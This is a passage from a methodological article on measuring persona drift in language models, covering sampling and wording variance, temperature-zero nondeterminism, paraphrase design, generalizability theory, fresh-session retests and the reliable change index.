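Prediction variance comes from differences between answers to the same question, and data variance comes from differences between the expected scores of different questions. In a drift study, the relevant score is the change on each probe, which will be larger for some probes than for others. Data variance does not matter if the conclusion concerns only these 20 probes. But if it concerns a persona that the probes are supposed to represent, another 20 probes might have given a different average, and resampling answers does not reduce that uncertainty.

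Across many comparisons between models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from the data was typically less than half the standard error from the predictions, so averaging repeated answers made small differences much easier to detect. All of these results come from tests with correct answers, and the balance may be different for persona ratings, especially if a conversation strongly affects a few probes and doesn't affect the rest.

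To estimate the data variance, researchers have to subtract the 1/K of the prediction variance that remains in the variance of the probe averages. This correction is like the one used above for σ_run². On MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting this correction produced errors of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

Hosted models can vary their answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a single answer may not be enough. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Willison quotes, researchers asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

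The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Batch size determines how the software splits up its sums. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the small differences pass through the model's layers and from one token to the next. When Thinking Machines used operations that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

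Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often rounding changes a token by running a small model on the same text, first alone and then in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 changed, all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone a second time changed none. Such rare changes add up in long answers. When the researchers had a model write solutions to mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the solutions written at one batch size differed somewhere from those written at the other.

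Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly in four open models. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens at a temperature of 1, a small shift δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and 0.01δ at p = 0.99. Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures, but the variation between resamples already includes that effect. Sending the requests for both conditions in mixed order helps prevent a busy period on the server from affecting only one of them.

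Short ratings are more repeatable than long texts, but they still vary between runs. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 120-item personality test three times at temperature zero, one item at a time. The three scores matched on 86.7 percent of the items.

Even with perfect repeatability, the single most likely answer hides most of what a drift study is meant to measure. Suppose a model rates a statement 4 with a probability of 90 percent at turn 0 and 55 percent at turn 50, and otherwise rates it 3. At temperature zero, it answers 4 both times, even though the expected rating has fallen from 3.90 to 3.55. Temperature zero can just as easily exaggerate a change. If the probability of a 4 falls from 51 to 49 percent, the temperature-zero answer drops from 4 to 3, while the expected rating falls by only 0.02.

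Lowering the temperature can also change where most of the noise comes from. On CRUXEval, a test about computer code, Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from sampling at 0.8 and from differences between the questions at 0.2.

### Estimating the noise at every checkpoint

The noise at turn 0 may be a poor estimate of the noise at turn 50. Sandhan and colleagues also gave the personality test with all earlier questions and answers left in the context. With this history, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave three identical scores on 71.7 percent of items, up from 40.8 percent, in runs at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Llama 3.1 8B did not become more consistent in the same test. In other experiments with personality questionnaires, including the conversation history made answers more variable.

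A team that measures the noise only at the start can therefore badly misjudge the noise at the end. Suppose a model rates a statement 3 in 99 percent of answers at turn 0 and in 60 percent at turn 50, and rates it 4 in the rest. The variance of one answer grows from 0.01 to 0.24. With five resamples at each end, the expected change of 0.39 points is 1.7 standard errors. If the team used the variance from turn 0 for both ends, it would report the same change as more than six standard errors.

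Transcript length can also affect repeatability, even at temperature zero. For one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not change the gap between the top two scores when the text was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed it in more than half of the steps. A researcher who checked repeatability at only one length could therefore miss the problem.

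Separate estimates also reveal changes in the noise itself. A model might answer 3 every time at turn 0 but answer 2, 3 and 4 equally often at turn 50. The average rating is the same, but the model's self-description has become much less consistent.

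## Rewording the probes and dividing the variation by source

Resampling answers to the same probe can't show whether a result depends on the probe's exact wording. A claim about a persona should also hold for other probes with the same meaning. If a model rates its own patience lower at turn 50 only when the probe contains the word "patient", the conversation may have changed how the model responds to that word and little else.

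Wording can affect a model's answers more than sampling does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and drawing five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, answers differed in correctness 17.2 percent of the time between wordings and 6.6 percent of the time within a wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

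Those questions have correct answers, but *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about the model itself. Its estimates of an effect for single items correlated at .54 with new estimates from identical texts and at .39 with new estimates from paraphrases, so they depended partly on the items' wording. The general finding held after rewording, with a positive average effect in every section of the questionnaire.

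### Writing and checking paraphrases

A paraphrase has to measure the same construct (the trait or value behind the question) as the original and use the same response scale and scoring direction.

Small edits can change a probe's meaning. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which tests reworded benchmark problems, accepts "half an hour" for "30 minutes" but rejects "72 hours" for "8 days". Personality items can't be checked by arithmetic in this way. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, changed the item "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects" to suit a language model. The adaptation is sensible, but the new item isn't a paraphrase, because a cheerful critic could agree with it and reject the original.

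A change in the answer format can distort results even more. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared five prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One prompt did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Messing excluded that prompt, and the prompt terms then explained 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. Including it and scoring the broken-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70 percent.

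The direction of scoring matters because models often favour one end of a scale. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but agreeing with the first indicates more of it and agreeing with the second indicates less. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality inventory with both kinds of item. People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, but models that gave high ratings to one kind tended to give high ratings to both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to this response bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people.

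If a long conversation makes a model more inclined to agree, every item on which agreement indicates the trait will appear to drift. A balanced set of probes can reveal this. Let F be the average rating on items where agreement indicates the trait, R the average on the reversed items and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose F rises from 3.6 to 3.9 on a five-point scale and R rises from 2.4 to 2.7. The trait estimate is 3.6 both times, but the bias grows from 0 to 0.3. A team without reversed items would have reported a 0.3-point change in the trait. Reversed items should therefore be separate probes with their own paraphrases.

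Most teams have a language model write the candidate rewordings. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, translated each question through a chain of languages and back into English, used another model to filter the results for equivalence, and kept a varied selection. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took 30 questions per trait, had a model write six versions of each from a checklist, and reviewed every version. Faghih and colleagues had people check their automatic filter on 1,072 pairs, and the people agreed with it on 97 to 98 percent of them. That check covered factual and mathematical questions, and equivalence is probably harder to judge when a question concerns feelings or values.

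Answers to different versions of one question tend to agree, so extra paraphrases do not count as extra probes in the statistics. Kaplan therefore treats the 180 versions as 30 independent units.

Researchers should also be careful about rewording a probe to get around refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, first asked models about "the role of God" because one model, AceGPT-7B, did not reliably answer the survey's own question, "How important is God". The reworded question was the noisiest of their ten. Restoring the original wording lowered its median noise-to-signal ratio from 1.45 to 0.95 and made the refusals visible again.

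### The same wording at every checkpoint, or a new one

A team with several wordings can use the same wording at every checkpoint or switch to a new one each time. Suppose that in the invented study, a probe's average rating varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4. As before, a single answer has a sampling standard deviation of 0.5, and the team draws five answers at each end.

With the same wording at both ends, the shift is part of both averages and disappears in the subtraction, so the standard deviation of one probe's change is still 0.32. With a new wording, two different shifts enter the difference, and the standard deviation rises to

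√(2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.25/5) = 0.65

A one-point change is then 1.5 standard deviations instead of about three. More resamples would hardly help, because the standard deviation with new wordings would still be 0.57 even if their number were unlimited.

Rewording also adds error to the average of all 20 probes. If the team switches to new wordings at turn 50 and uses them in all 12 conversations, the switch adds 0.32/20 = 0.016 to the variance of the average change. The standard error grows from 0.089 to 0.155, so the drop of 0.25 is only 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.8. The team could not detect this added error from the spread between conversations, because the new wordings push every conversation in the same direction.

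Repeating a probe in the same wording does not affect later answers if each answer comes from a separate copy of the conversation that is then discarded, because no copy contains an earlier answer to the probe.

### When wording interacts with context

Keeping a probe's wording fixed cancels the wording's effect completely only if that effect is the same in both contexts. In a fresh chat, a model might answer both "Do you ever get tired?" and "Can a language model get tired?" with a plain no. After fifty turns of debugging, it might answer the first with a joke about the long session and the second still with a plain no. Whether a team reported drift would then depend on which question it used.

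Suppose this interaction adds a further random shift to each wording at each checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With one fixed wording and five resamples, the standard deviation of a probe's change between two checkpoints is √(2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.25/5) = 0.42. If the team instead asks the same five wordings once each at both checkpoints, it falls to √(2 × 0.04/5 + 2 × 0.25/5) = 0.34 with the same number of answers. The best design for a drift study is therefore usually a fixed set of several wordings, repeated in full at every checkpoint.

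### Item order and the experiments of Tosato and colleagues

When a model answers several items in one conversation, the earlier items become part of the context for the later ones. Tosato and colleagues measured how much this affects the answers, in work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), plus two Claude models in one experiment. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated one item at a time from 1 to 5, with their earlier answers still in the context.

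In the main experiment, each model answered the items in 250 random orders at temperature zero. Larger models were more consistent, but ratings of a single item still varied with a standard deviation above 0.3 in models above 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The evidence at that size is limited because Llama 3.1 405B was the only such model in the main experiment. The two DeepSeek models, which are larger, were used only in tests of step-by-step reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, where sampling adds to the variation.

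The researchers also used a language model to write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of them checked and improved. In the four models above 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing increased the variation beyond that from reordering (p < .01). The increase was not significant in the 19 smaller models (p = .244), perhaps because reordering already made their responses vary so much that new wordings added little.

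The study measured the effect of conversation history by comparing paraphrased items asked in a running conversation with paraphrased items asked in separate chats. History made the smaller models' ratings much more variable and the four larger models' ratings less variable. Both results have p-values below .001, but a signed-rank test on four models cannot give a p-value below .06, so the test on the larger models must have counted individual questions as observations. Whether its result extends to other large models is therefore less certain than the p-value suggests.

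For drift studies, the finding on history means that the spread between wordings can change as context accumulates. When it does, the effect of a fixed wording does not fully cancel between checkpoints. But the history here consisted of other questionnaire items that also varied from run to run, so part of the extra spread comes from the history itself. Putting each probe in its own copy of the conversation removes item-order effects. Otherwise, the team should use the same order, or the same set of several orders, at every checkpoint.

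The data from Tosato and colleagues support the claim that one rating of one item is an unreliable measurement. This claim is narrower than their conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour.

### Dividing the variation into components

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as one draw from all the conditions under which a researcher could have taken it. A score in a drift study can be written as a sum:

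score = overall mean + probe + wording + scorer + interactions + sampling

If these terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. The part that comes from each source is called a variance component. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors, such as a scorer being strict only about certain probes. Ding and colleagues found a large interaction between probe and context in ContextEcho. In six models from different organisations, the average drift gap was 0.61 for questions about coding preferences but only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?"

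Estimating the components requires a crossed design, which combines every level of one source with every level of another. For instance, every scorer rates every answer, and every wording appears at every checkpoint. The wordings are nested within probes, since each wording belongs to a single probe.

The arithmetic is simple when every wording gets the same number of answers. Suppose the team runs a pilot study with 20 probes, five wordings of each probe and five answers to each wording.

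1. Answers to the same wording have an average variance of 0.25. This is the sampling component.
2. The five average ratings for the wordings of a probe have a variance of 0.21. Sampling accounts for 0.25/5 = 0.05 of this, which leaves 0.16 for wording, a standard deviation of 0.4.
3. The team repeats the same wordings at turn 50 and computes the change for each. Within a probe, these changes have a variance of 0.18. Sampling at the two ends accounts for 0.10, which leaves 0.08 for the interaction between wording and checkpoint.

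For uneven data, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model by restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the averages also being estimates. Messing does this with standard software.

Subtraction can give a negative variance estimate when the true component is small. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting such estimates to zero. The study had only one score for each combination of essay writer, task and scoring system, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from pure error. ContextEcho has the same limitation because it has only one answer per combination.

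### Deciding what to buy more of

The components can predict the precision of a study that nobody has run yet. With n conversation runs, P probes, W wordings of each and K answers per wording at each end, the variance of the average change is

V(run)/n + V(wording)/(PW) + V(sampling)/(nPWK)

In the invented study, the variance between runs is 0.09, the wording interaction contributes 0.08, and sampling contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Adding more conversations does not shrink the wording interaction's contribution, because every conversation uses the same wordings.

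| Runs | Wordings per probe | Answers per wording | Run part | Wording part | Sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.0075 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.109 |
| 12 | 1 | 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0040 | 0.00002 | 0.107 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.093 |
| 24 | 5 | 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.069 |

Collecting one answer to each of five wordings improves precision more than collecting five answers to one wording and then 95 more, and it takes no more model calls than the first five answers. After that, the team should run more conversations.

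Many studies instead report a reliability coefficient, which is the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations by language models, uses one to decide whether to add repetitions or models. Reliability coefficients depend on how much the measured objects differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate and got coefficients from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the spread of the answers it rated. A predicted standard error in rating points is easier to compare with a drift score.

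### Variation from the scorer

A team that uses one judge model with one scoring instruction can't estimate the scorer component, because nothing about the scorer varies. Zhu explains that the judge's errors then end up in the other components. Asking the same judge again measures only its sampling noise. To estimate the scorer component, the team has to vary the scoring instruction or the judge model and have every version rate the same answers from both checkpoints.

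There is no known method for writing a good instruction. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 judge prompts on six features, including syntax and length, and found none that consistently raised agreement between judge models. Averaging over several instructions is safer than searching for the best one.

A scorer can also make a model look more sensitive to the wording of the probes than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation between templates to rigid scoring rules, which rejected correct answers that were phrased unexpectedly. The variation fell substantially when language models judged the answers instead.

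### What published decompositions have found

The largest source of variation differs from study to study. For safety ratings of 141 model replies, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average, while the prompt's own effect accounted for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which is scored without a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent. In Kaplan's drift study, the scorer contributed little of the variation.

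The share of variance that comes from the prompt can also depend on which outcome is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4 percent of the variance in their number, while differences between repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11 and 34 percent, respectively. Most of the prompts used different strategies, such as giving an example or assigning a creative persona, so 36 percent is far too high an estimate for paraphrases.

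Nguyen and Ahmad measured sampling noise and wording noise separately in 12 models' answers to ten items from an international values survey. For sampling noise, they repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For wording noise, they kept the question fixed and used 30 versions of the system prompt, written in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They divided the sum of the two standard deviations by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42 percent), meaning that in those pairs the combined noise was larger than the differences between models.

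Adding standard deviations instead of their squares overstates the noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. The settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the opposite effect, because they allowed no random variation and so made its measured sampling noise zero. Yet on the acceptability of homosexuality, 25 of 29 alternative system prompts gave a different rating from the first. A drift study should also compare the noise with the size of the change rather than with the spread between models.

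Percentages can also mislead when models differ in their total noise. Kunievsky and Evans asked five models 24 kinds of estimation question, each with 12 sets of facts and ten paraphrases, and drew 25 answers to every version. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variance in larger models. The two smallest models' answers varied so much at random that neither the facts nor the wording explained much, so their smaller wording share does not mean they were more robust in any useful sense. Researchers should therefore publish the variance components in rating points as well as in percent.

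When a study leaves out a source of variation, its standard errors are too small. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. Collecting more data made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed around the result of one configuration. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, nominal 95 percent intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target value only 78 percent of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

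Messing's figures are for average scores, though, not changes between two checkpoints. Constant errors cancel when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from the other's. A drift study that keeps the same wordings and judge therefore needs to add only the variance from their interactions with the checkpoint, and its standard errors are probably less far off. If the wordings change at each checkpoint, their errors no longer cancel.

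### Wording sensitivity as a finding

Faghih and colleagues argue that variation between wordings, treated so far as an error to remove, is a property of the model and worth reporting, since users phrase the same request in many ways. For each question, they measure the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average on MMLU, but Llama 3 8B is 10.0 points more likely to answer a question correctly in all five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to answer it correctly in at least one.

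The argument applies well to personas because they are supposed to be stable patterns. Suppose that at turn 0, a model answers five of ten yes-or-no probes in character under every wording and the other five in character under none. At turn 50, it answers each of the ten in character under half of the wordings. The average is 50 percent both times, so a test of the average would not detect drift, even though no probe now gets a consistent answer. A team can detect this change by reporting the wording component and the share of probes whose answers agree across all wordings at each checkpoint.

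If the team wants its conclusion about average drift to cover wordings it did not try, the standard error should include the interaction between wording and checkpoint, even when the team treats wording sensitivity as a finding.

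## Retesting in fresh contexts and setting a threshold for real change

Resamples drawn one after another usually come from the same model version, on the same service and with the same settings. If the provider replaces the model between Monday and Friday, the answers from each day will agree with one another, but the difference between the two sets will look like drift. A fresh-context retest guards against this by repeating the same probes in a new session with no history, where the conversation cannot have influenced the answers.

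### How to run the retests

1. Before the study starts, put the full set of probes in several new sessions, with the same system prompt and settings as in the conversations.
2. During data collection, add a new session to every batch of conversation measurements, and send both kinds of request in mixed order.
3. After the last conversation, repeat the first step.
4. With every answer, save the provider, the exact model version, the date and time, and all settings.

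Lin recommends retesting through an API rather than a chat website, because an API lets researchers choose an exact model version. Websites may also add memory or custom instructions that carry over between sessions.

The provider matters even when the model's name stays the same. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) obtained about 80 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers from the developer's own service and the rest from Microsoft's Azure, because Azure limited the number of requests. If a drift study switched services halfway through, its early and late checkpoints could come from different servers.

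When the average answer in fresh sessions shifts by more than sampling noise, the model or the service has changed. Suppose the team in the invented study ran its turn-0 probes one week and its turn-50 probes the next, and the fresh-session average fell by 0.15 points between the two weeks. That leaves only 0.10 of the 0.25-point drop that could be due to the conversation. With 20 fresh sessions in each week, the change in the fresh-session average has a standard error of 0.035. Combining this with the conversations' standard error of 0.089 gives 0.096, so the remaining drop is only about one standard error.

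The subtraction assumes that the update affected short and long contexts equally. If a provider changed only how its service handles long histories, the conversation scores would change while the fresh retest scores stayed the same.

A team that has saved its transcripts can avoid part of the problem by running the turn-0 and turn-50 probes on the same afternoon, in mixed order. But waiting too long is risky because providers withdraw models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) lacks one condition for four models because the hosting service had retired them or kept limiting requests between rounds of data collection.

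Lin suggests running 5 to 100 sessions, depending on how much the answers vary. Another option is to keep adding sessions until the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is within ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. That target is too loose to detect a small drift, because the difference between two such means has an interval of about ±0.28, which is wider than the drop in the invented study.

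### Test-retest correlation and the intraclass correlation

Researchers usually summarize a retest with the test-retest correlation, r. They measure a group of models or personas twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A shift that changes every score equally does not affect r. If every score falls by exactly half a point, r is still 1, so a high r does not rule out a silent update.

The intraclass correlation in its simplest form, ICC(1), treats the repeated measurements as interchangeable and counts a common shift as error:

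ICC = V(between) / [V(between) + V(error)]

V(between) is the variance of the true scores across the group, and V(error) is the variance of repeated scores for the same model or persona.

Like other reliability coefficients, both depend on how much the members of the group differ. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The ICC is 0.96 if the standard deviation of the true scores is 1, but 0.50 if it is 0.2, even though the answers are equally noisy in both groups.

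Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured the ICC of language models that answered a 68-item Lithuanian workplace questionnaire as employees, using the profiles of real people. For 31 models, they repeated a panel of 30 employees 20 times, with a new random seed for each call. The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. For 23 models, it was at least 0.78, a published figure for people who answer twice.

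These coefficients measure how well the repeats distinguish the 30 employees. A low value can mean either that a model's answers are noisy or that it gives all the employees much the same answers. The audit also reports the noise in rating points. The average answer to an item differed by only 0.05 points between two repeats, but each average covers 30 employees. If their errors are independent, a single employee's answers would differ by about √30 times as much, or 0.27 points.

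### From reliability to a threshold

The error in rating points follows from the reliability in three steps. Assume that each observed score is a true score plus an independent error. The observed variance, SD², is then V(between) + V(error). The reliability r is V(between)/SD², so the error variance must be SD²(1 − r). Its square root is the standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Contreras's data show why this number is more useful than r. The questionnaire covers behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation, within about a week in March 2026. The correlation between scores from the first 15 runs and the last 15 was between .965 and .994 on all five scales.

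| Scale | SD between models | r | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 0.32 | .965 | 0.060 |
| Responsiveness | 0.66 | .991 | 0.063 |

Deference has the lowest correlation of the five scales because the models' self-ratings differ less on it. Its error is no larger than that of Responsiveness. Even near-perfect repeatability does not mean that the answers describe behaviour. The self-reports correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings of the same models' behaviour.

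Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a reliable change index to judge whether a psychotherapy client had changed by more than measurement error. For a first score x₁ and a second score x₂, it is

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / (√2 × SEM)

The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing has changed, RC falls outside ±1.96 in 5 percent of cases. Without the √2, that would happen in about 17 percent. According to the reference page *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, the index's developers published a wrong formula in 1984 and corrected it in 1986. Several variants are still in use, and the review *Reliable change and the reliable change index* asks researchers to state exactly which method they used.

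Suppose a team assigns 30 personas to one model and retests them in fresh sessions. The personas' scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a test-retest correlation of .90.

1. The SEM is 0.8 × √0.10 = 0.25.
2. The standard error of a difference is √2 × 0.25 = 0.36.
3. The threshold for reliable change is 1.96 × 0.36 = 0.70 points.

One persona scores 3.4 before a conversation and 2.9 after it. Its RC is −0.5/0.36 = −1.4, so the change could easily be noise, even though most psychologists would call the reliability high. If the team averaged five complete administrations before the conversation and five after, the threshold would fall to 0.31 and the same change would clearly exceed it. Even then, the result would apply only to this transcript, because fresh retests don't capture variation between conversation runs.

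With language models, there is usually no need to estimate the SEM from r. A therapist may have only one score from before treatment and one from after, but a model can fill in the same questionnaire in 50 new sessions, and the standard deviation of those 50 scores is its SEM. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues provide such data for seven models without an assigned persona, which rated their own symptoms of attention deficit disorder on a scale from 0 to 36. The standard deviation was 0.88 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Multiplying by 1.96 × √2 gives thresholds of 2.4 and 17.4 points. If DeepSeek filled in the questionnaire once at the start of a conversation and once at the end, its score would therefore have to change by almost half the scale to exceed the threshold.

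A change can pass the threshold and still be too small to matter. Jacobson and Truax also required clients to move out of the range of the dysfunctional population or into the range of the functional one. A drift study could likewise state in advance how large a change must be to matter to users.

### Assumptions that fail for models

The index uses the same error at both ends, but a model's answers may become noisier as a conversation grows. When GPT 5.1 played a persona with strong symptoms, three judge models, including GPT 5.1 itself, rated its text. Their average rating had a standard deviation of 1.63 points across separate sessions, which gives a threshold of 4.5. In long conversations, the standard deviation was 1.97 at turn 6 and 2.73 at turn 18. The threshold is then

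1.96 × √(1.97² + 2.73²) = 6.6

or somewhat less, because lasting differences between conversations cancel in the subtraction. The average rating fell by 5.5 points, so a typical conversation would pass the first threshold and might fail the second. (The average itself, over nearly 60 conversations, has a standard error below 0.5, and its fall is beyond doubt.) *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* discusses a version of the index that allows for unequal variance at the two ends.

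Bounded scales cause a different error. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a persona with few symptoms, reported an average score of 0.02 out of 36, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The formula gives a threshold of 0.4 points, so a change of one point would count as reliable. But the noise is this small only because the scores have almost no room to vary, and it will probably grow once a conversation moves the persona away from zero. Errors near the end of a scale are also far from normally distributed. A team can avoid assuming normality by comparing many pairs of fresh sessions and setting the threshold at the difference that only 5 percent of the pairs exceed, but this still doesn't measure the noise higher up the scale.

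Using a reliability from another population can make the threshold much too low. For example, if a published r of .98 comes from a varied group of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.66, the SEM in that group is 0.093. A team whose own personas have a standard deviation of only 0.3 might combine it with the published r and get an SEM of 0.042. If the team's scores are as noisy as the published group's, that is less than half their actual SEM.

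Internal consistency, which measures how well a questionnaire's items agree, is also a poor substitute for r because it gives little information about how much a score would change in another session. In the Lithuanian audit, it was higher for the models than for people in 79 percent of the combinations of model and subscale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this partly to the models using a narrower range of the scale.

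### Reloaded sessions as a floor for identity drift

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* uses retests in new sessions to set a minimum threshold for identity drift. The researchers gave three open models the same persona, memories and rules. Each model then responded five times to each of 96 workplace scenarios, under pressure to break a rule. To measure replication variance, the researchers loaded the same configuration into a new session and repeated the full test.

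Reloading a model changed the share of compliant decisions by −0.5, −0.8 and +0.2 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Replacing one model with another changed the share by 3.3, 2.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the pair. Under the study's rule, a replacement counts as drift if its confidence interval excludes zero and the difference is larger than the one from reloading. Two of the three pairs met this rule, although the interval for the 2.5-point difference began at only 0.1.

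The principle is sound, but one reload per model gives a very unreliable floor. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the floor was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to 3.1. Judging by that interval, two sessions of the unchanged model would differ by more than 0.2 points about 90 percent of the time. The floor therefore excludes almost nothing, and the other half of the rule provides the protection against false alarms. With ten or more reloads, the researchers could have based the floor on the spread of the differences instead of on a single difference.

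The choice of measurement also mattered, because ratings of the models' stated intentions would have made all three look alike. Before seeing a scenario, the models stated how they would handle pressure to break a rule, and a judge model rated their commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run.

### Stable sessions and changing conversations

Agreement between fresh sessions cannot show whether a persona stays stable during a conversation, because each session starts without the earlier turns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested stability both between sessions and within conversations. In 3,473 separate sessions, a model described a typical working day and filled in the symptom questionnaire. In another 1,370 conversations, a model talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns.

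Across separate sessions, the personas were easy to tell apart, and observer ratings of the strong-symptom persona had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Within conversations, however, its average rating fell by 3.5 points and the moderate persona's fell by 2.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most variable ratings of the strong-symptom persona across sessions but one of the smallest declines within conversations, 1.6 points. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that a persona can be consistent across sessions and still change during a conversation.

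One likely reason the self-reports stayed level is that the persona prompt was still in the context, so a model could answer the questionnaire from its instructions no matter how it had been talking.

The decline is also easy to miss in the published variance components, where turn accounts for only 1.3 percent of the variance in observer ratings. As with run-to-run variation, this share is small partly because the deliberate contrast between personas inflates the total variance. The statistical model also estimates a single effect of turn for all personas, so the slight rise in ratings of the low-symptom and default personas partly offsets the decline.

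A rating may fall even if the persona hasn't faded. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved away from situations in which the symptoms would show, and that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Rating excerpts of equal length from early and late turns would test the second explanation.

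## Correcting drift scores that read above zero without drift

The reliable change index keeps the sign of a change, so its values scatter around zero when nothing has drifted. Many other drift scores are distances, which can't be negative. Examples are the absolute difference between two ratings, the cosine distance between the embeddings of two texts, and a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. If noise moves a rating up by 0.3 points in one conversation and down by 0.3 in the next, the signed changes average zero, but the absolute changes average 0.3. A drift score's average when there is no drift is its noise floor.

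For ratings, the floor can be calculated from the sampling standard deviation. Let X and Y be two independent answers from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. The difference X − Y has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × σ.
2. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected distance:

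E|X − Y| = √2 × σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

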